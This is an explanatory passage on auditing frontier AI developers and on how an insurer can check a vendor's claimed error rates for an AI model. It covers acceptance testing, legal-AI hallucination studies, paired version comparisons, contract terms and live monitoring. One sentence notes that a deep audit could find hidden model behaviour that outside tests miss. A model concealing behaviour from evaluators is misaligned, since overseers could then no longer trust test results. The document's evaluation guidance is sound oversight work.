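The most detailed proposal for auditing the developers themselves is *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of a leading developer can justify. The levels differ mainly in how much private information the auditors see, how long they have, and how much they have to rely on the company's own claims.

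Level 1 is close to the best of current practice. Outside experts examine a system for a limited time, with limited access to the company's unpublished information. At Levels 2 and 3 the auditors get progressively deeper access and rely less on what the company tells them. Level 4 involves continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues compare Level 4 to the verification that countries would need for an international AI treaty. They recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them, because auditors still lack some of the techniques that the higher levels would require.

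A scale like this would address part of Desai's complaint. A developer could no longer call both a two-week test and a year of close inspection an "independent assessment" and leave readers to guess the difference. But the scale would not settle who pays, and a developer could still look for a lenient firm to do a Level 2 audit.

The insurer would benefit indirectly, since it buys its assistant from a vendor that rents the model. An audit of the model's developer could establish things that neither the vendor nor the insurer can check, such as whether the developer protects customer data as it claims, whether it reports its safety tests honestly, and how it controls changes to its models. A deep enough audit could also look for hidden behaviour that no outside test would reveal. Between two equally good models, the one with the Level 2 audit would be the safer choice for the vendor.

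No level would give the insurer an error rate for its assistant. Even a Level 4 audit would cover only the developer's systems and practices, and the developer has never seen the insurer's policy documents or the vendor's search component.

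## How a client checks the evidence, and when it expires

Suppose a regional insurer that mainly sells home insurance is considering using the same assistant to answer about 10,000 questions a month. The vendor sends the insurer the report on release 4.2, a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. The release report's main result is a material error rate of 2.0% on 1,200 questions from another insurer's customers. The regional insurer needs to know whether to expect the same rate, and for how long.

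### Reading the vendor's file

It makes sense to start with the checks that take a few minutes and could make the rest unnecessary.

1. Does the tested version match the one on offer? The client should compare the release, underlying model, instructions and filters in the report with those in the draft contract. If the vendor tested release 4.2 and is selling 5.0, the client can stop here and ask for a new test.
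2. Do the test questions resemble the client's own? Suppose the assistant made 15 errors on the 300 questions about cover (5%) and 9 on the other 900 (1%). If half of the regional insurer's questions concern cover, it should expect an error rate of about 3%, not 2%.
3. Who scored the answers, and who chose the tasks? In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) of Thomson Reuters describes experienced attorneys reviewing the company's legal assistant on 50 tasks from the company's own benchmark. A buyer should ask who employed the attorneys and who picked the 50.
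4. What did the vendor leave out? The number of questions asked should equal the number marked, plus any timeouts and exclusions that the report explains. Refusals need their own line.
5. Are the raw replies available? The client can pick 50 of the passed answers by number and ask to see them. Re-marking them takes one person about two and a half hours. If three turn out to be wrong, the 2.0% is hard to believe.
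6. What did the certificate cover? It should name the product, the configuration and the dates. Since AIUC-1 requires regular retests, the client should ask for the latest results as well as the badge.

### An acceptance test with 200 questions

Even a good file only contains results for other people's questions, so the regional insurer should test the product on some of its own before it signs. It draws 200 questions at random from its call transcripts and puts them to a trial version that uses the insurer's policy documents. The vendor does not see the questions in advance. Two claims handlers mark every answer, which takes about 20 hours in total, and they find 9 material errors (4.5%).

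At the vendor's rate of 2%, the client would expect 4 errors. The chance of 9 or more is

1 − Σ C(200, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(200−k), summed over k = 0 to 8,

which is about 2%. The client should therefore doubt that 2% describes its own use. The 95% interval for its own rate runs from 2.4% to 8.3%, or about 240 to 830 wrong answers a month.

This does not show that the vendor's report was wrong. Based on the question mix alone, the expected error rate was 3%, and at that rate about 15% of such tests would produce 9 or more errors. The result also depends on how a few answers were marked. If a third handler decided that two of the nine errors were trivial, 7 would remain, and a product with a 2% error rate would produce at least 7 in about 11% of such tests.

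The client should next have that third handler re-mark the nine answers, mixed with correct ones so the handler can't tell which are which. It should then look for a pattern, such as six errors about the same flood clause, and ask the vendor whether the trial version had the same settings as the tested one. If the gap remains, 600 fresh questions would do much to settle it, because a 2% rate would produce about 12 errors and a 4.5% rate about 27. The client should judge the claim on the new questions alone, since it ordered the second test only because the first looked bad. If it finds 18 errors (3%), the most likely explanation is that the question mix caused most of the gap and the first 200 questions produced some extra errors by chance.

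Passing the first test would have been weaker evidence than it seems, because a product with a 4% error rate, twice the advertised one, would make 8 errors or fewer in 59% of such tests.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Some clients cannot spare the experts for a proper test. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing an AI product without developing hard metrics, because checking the answers took so much work. Such clients can look for independent tests. One of the best known evaluated legal research tools.

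LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested these claims with 202 preregistered legal questions. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 were about particular jurisdictions or recent changes, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise.

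The researchers pasted each question into the product by hand and scored the answers themselves. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and answers without citations as incomplete. A fourth marker, who had not seen the first marks, scored a sample of 48 answers and agreed on 85.4% of them (a kappa of 0.77).

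| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | About 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without a legal database. Ask Practical Law AI had the same 17% hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, largely because it left many questions unanswered. When it did answer, it hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

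The products listed the documents they had retrieved, so the team could also identify likely causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's.

Both companies objected to the study. Of Thomson Reuters' products, the first version covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches how-to guides and not case law. The company complained that this was the wrong tool to test, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that they had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times and not received it. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

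In its reply to the new results, Thomson Reuters reported about 90% accuracy in its own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask. That is a fair objection to treating 33% as the rate in everyday use, and Magesh and colleagues agree that they did not set out to estimate that rate. They wanted to know whether document search had solved the problem, as the vendors claimed.

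However, the question mix probably does not explain the whole gap. If the rare types were the false-premise and simple factual questions, and Westlaw had failed all 52 of them, its accuracy on the other 150 would still have been only about 57%. Even the company's own 90% figure means that one answer in ten is inaccurate or otherwise deficient, which is hard to reconcile with "avoiding" hallucinations.

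LexisNexis told LawNext that the researchers had used a wider definition of hallucination, that its own analysis found a much lower rate, and that it had since released a better version. Its advertised claim was about linked citations, by which it meant that they refer to real documents. An answer can meet that standard and still be wrong. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

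The company publicised the study's favourable comparison with Ask Practical Law AI in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, while acknowledging that a true head-to-head comparison had been difficult. It also changed its advertising. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* found that the company had retitled a blog post, changing the description of its citations from "hallucination-free" to "trustworthy".

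### Newer tests of legal AI

Vals AI, an American testing firm, has since compared more products, but vendors can decline to take part. Its first legal report, in February 2025, covered four products on seven tasks, and Lexis+ AI withdrew from the published sections, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research that October compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 questions. All four AI products beat the lawyers and scored within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). A spread that small on 200 questions could easily be due to chance, so the test is a poor basis for choosing among the four.

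The three largest legal research platforms are missing from the results. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test did not suit enterprise tools. That may be true, but if vendors can withdraw after taking part, the published scores will tend to overstate how well the products on the market perform.

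A client should also read the original report before relying on a vendor's account of it. Alexi announced that the October test had confirmed its "advantages in accuracy, authoritative citations, speed, and reliability". Counsel Stack scored highest in that test, so Alexi may have meant advantages over the lawyers.

Several tests from 2026 cover models or research systems instead of commercial products. In *LegalHalluLens* (2026), four models reviewed 510 contracts, and between 50.9% and 56.5% of the clauses they found contained errors in content. Gemini 3 Flash came first on that measure but last once the count included clauses the models made up, so a vendor could choose whichever measure favours its model.

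In November, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on civil legal problems. The models were better at explaining the law than at referring people to local services, where they met 30% to 50% of the criteria (EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026)). An insurer's assistant might likewise explain a customer's cover correctly but recommend a builder the insurer has not approved.

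Courts have found errors in newer products too. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The cases cited in the brief were real. The incident shows that the product can still produce such errors, but not how often it does.

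### What makes a test result expire

The Stanford results were already going out of date before they were published. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during the study, and LexisNexis released a new version as the first round of tests ended. The peer-reviewed article appeared a year later. Its finding that document search had not eliminated hallucinations in 2024 is still sound, but its hallucination rates of 17% and 33% are too old for a client choosing a product today.

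A new underlying model is the clearest reason to retest, even if it is better in general. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) combined four models with two search components and tested the eight resulting systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of the answers contained at least one statement that the reference material contradicted or did not support. The results for two of the models on data protection law were as follows.

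| Search component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| By keyword | 30.9% | 20.1% |
| By meaning | 20.1% | 36.2% |

Upgrading the model reduced the rate with keyword search but raised it sharply with search by meaning. The civil code results followed the same pattern. A vendor that had tested the upgrade with only one search component would have been wrong to expect the same result with the other. These were research systems, and the data protection set had only 149 questions, so the exact rates would not carry over to a commercial product. The results are still a good reason to test the new combination of model and search component.

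New users can change the hallucination rate even if the product stays the same. Das and colleagues found that questions in the style of legal experts generally led to fewer hallucinations than those in the style of ordinary citizens. If the regional insurer tests the assistant with its call-centre staff and then opens it to the public, the staff results no longer represent how the assistant is used.

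| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The underlying model | The whole suite, and the checks on any automated judge |
| Instructions, filters or search | The whole suite, because one part can affect the others |
| Policy documents | Questions on the changed topics, after correcting the answer key |
| Users, languages or permitted uses | A fresh sample of the new questions |
| Nothing that anyone has announced | A fixed set of questions at regular intervals, in case of a silent change |

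A serious incident can expose a gap in the test even when it does not refute the claimed error rate. Suppose the assistant promises flood cover to a homeowner who has none. If it answers about 5,000 questions on cover a month, a claim of fewer than 1% serious errors allows for almost 50 a month, so a single case does not refute it. But if the assistant used a policy that the insurer had withdrawn, and the test used only current documents, the test could not have found the fault. The client should then suspend its reliance on the result for that topic, search past answers for others that used the same document, and add the case to the test suite.

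### Comparing two versions

Six months later, the vendor moves the assistant to a new underlying model and calls it release 5.0. It runs both releases on the same 1,200 questions, and the errors rise from 24 to 36.

| | 5.0 right | 5.0 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 right | 1,156 | 20 |
| 4.2 wrong | 8 | 16 |

If the vendor treats these as two separate samples, the increase is 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 2.25. The interval includes zero, so the vendor might report "no statistically significant change".

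But both releases answered the same questions, so only the 28 on which they differ matter. Release 5.0 fixed 8 of these and broke 20. If the releases were equally good, each of the 28 would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

2 × Σ C(28, k) / 2²⁸, summed over k = 0 to 8,

or about 0.036. This is an exact version of McNemar's test. The paired interval for the increase runs from about 0.1 to 1.9 points, so release 5.0 is probably worse on questions like these.

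Someone should read the 20 new errors before the client decides what to do. If 12 of them come from one table that the new model misreads, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 12, and the p-value is too low. The vendor may be able to fix that table in a day. If the errors are scattered and several are serious, the client has good reason to stay on 4.2.

The comparison could also make the new release look better than it is if the vendor has since fixed the answers to some of the 24 failed questions one by one. Testing both releases on a few hundred new questions would be fairer.

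### Contract terms on changes and retesting

The client can run this comparison only if it knows about the change and can still use the old release. A clause for the assistant might read:

> The vendor will give 30 days' notice before changing the underlying model, instructions, search component or filters. With the notice, it will send results for both versions on the agreed questions, including every answer that changed from right to wrong. The client may test the new version on its own questions and may stay on the old one for 90 days. The vendor may make urgent security fixes at once, but must report them within two working days and retest within ten.

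Without the exception for security fixes, a vendor would have to leave a known vulnerability open for a month. The vendor also depends on the model's developer, which may give less notice or withdraw the old model sooner. The vendor should therefore rent a model version that doesn't change where it can, and promise to pass on the developer's notices as soon as they arrive.

The contract should say who pays for retests. A reasonable split is for the vendor to pay when it changes the product, and for the client to pay when it adds a language or a new group of users. The client needs access to all the results, including failed and abandoned runs, with the raw replies and retrieved documents.

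Clients should also check that the contract lets them test the product. LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated access, which Magesh and colleagues gave as one reason for using only 202 questions. The regional insurer should secure the right to run automated tests at an agreed volume and to show the results to its regulator and an outside tester.

Incident reports should cover failures at the vendor's other clients if the same fault could affect this client. If the assistant misreads another insurer's table of flood limits, the regional insurer needs to know within days, but it doesn't need the other insurer's name. The contract has to define reportable incidents, such as any serious error that reached a customer or any disclosure of personal data. The accuracy warranty is a separate promise, but its remedies should apply if the vendor makes a change without notice.

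### Monitoring live answers

After launch, the client can test the assistant on real questions from policyholders. Suppose the regional insurer accepted the assistant at a 3% material error rate. Each month the insurer draws 400 answers at random, removes the personal details, and has a claims handler mark them, which takes about 20 hours. It expects 12 material errors and investigates if it finds 20 or more.

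With that rule, an unchanged product would set off a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the error rate doubled to 6%, the client would notice in the first month a little over 80% of the time. A rise to 4% would add 100 wrong answers a month, but the client would notice it in the first month less than a fifth of the time. Combining several months of results makes small rises easier to detect, provided the product has not changed during that time.

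The random sample can miss rare and serious errors, so the client can also mark extra answers about floods after a storm, and every answer that led to a complaint or that staff overruled. Like red-team results, these extra answers should be left out of the overall rate.

Running the same small set of questions every week helps the client work out why the live error rate has risen. If the results on that set have stayed the same, policyholders have probably started asking different questions, and the client needs a new sample. If those results have also got worse, the product has probably changed, and the client should ask the vendor what it did.
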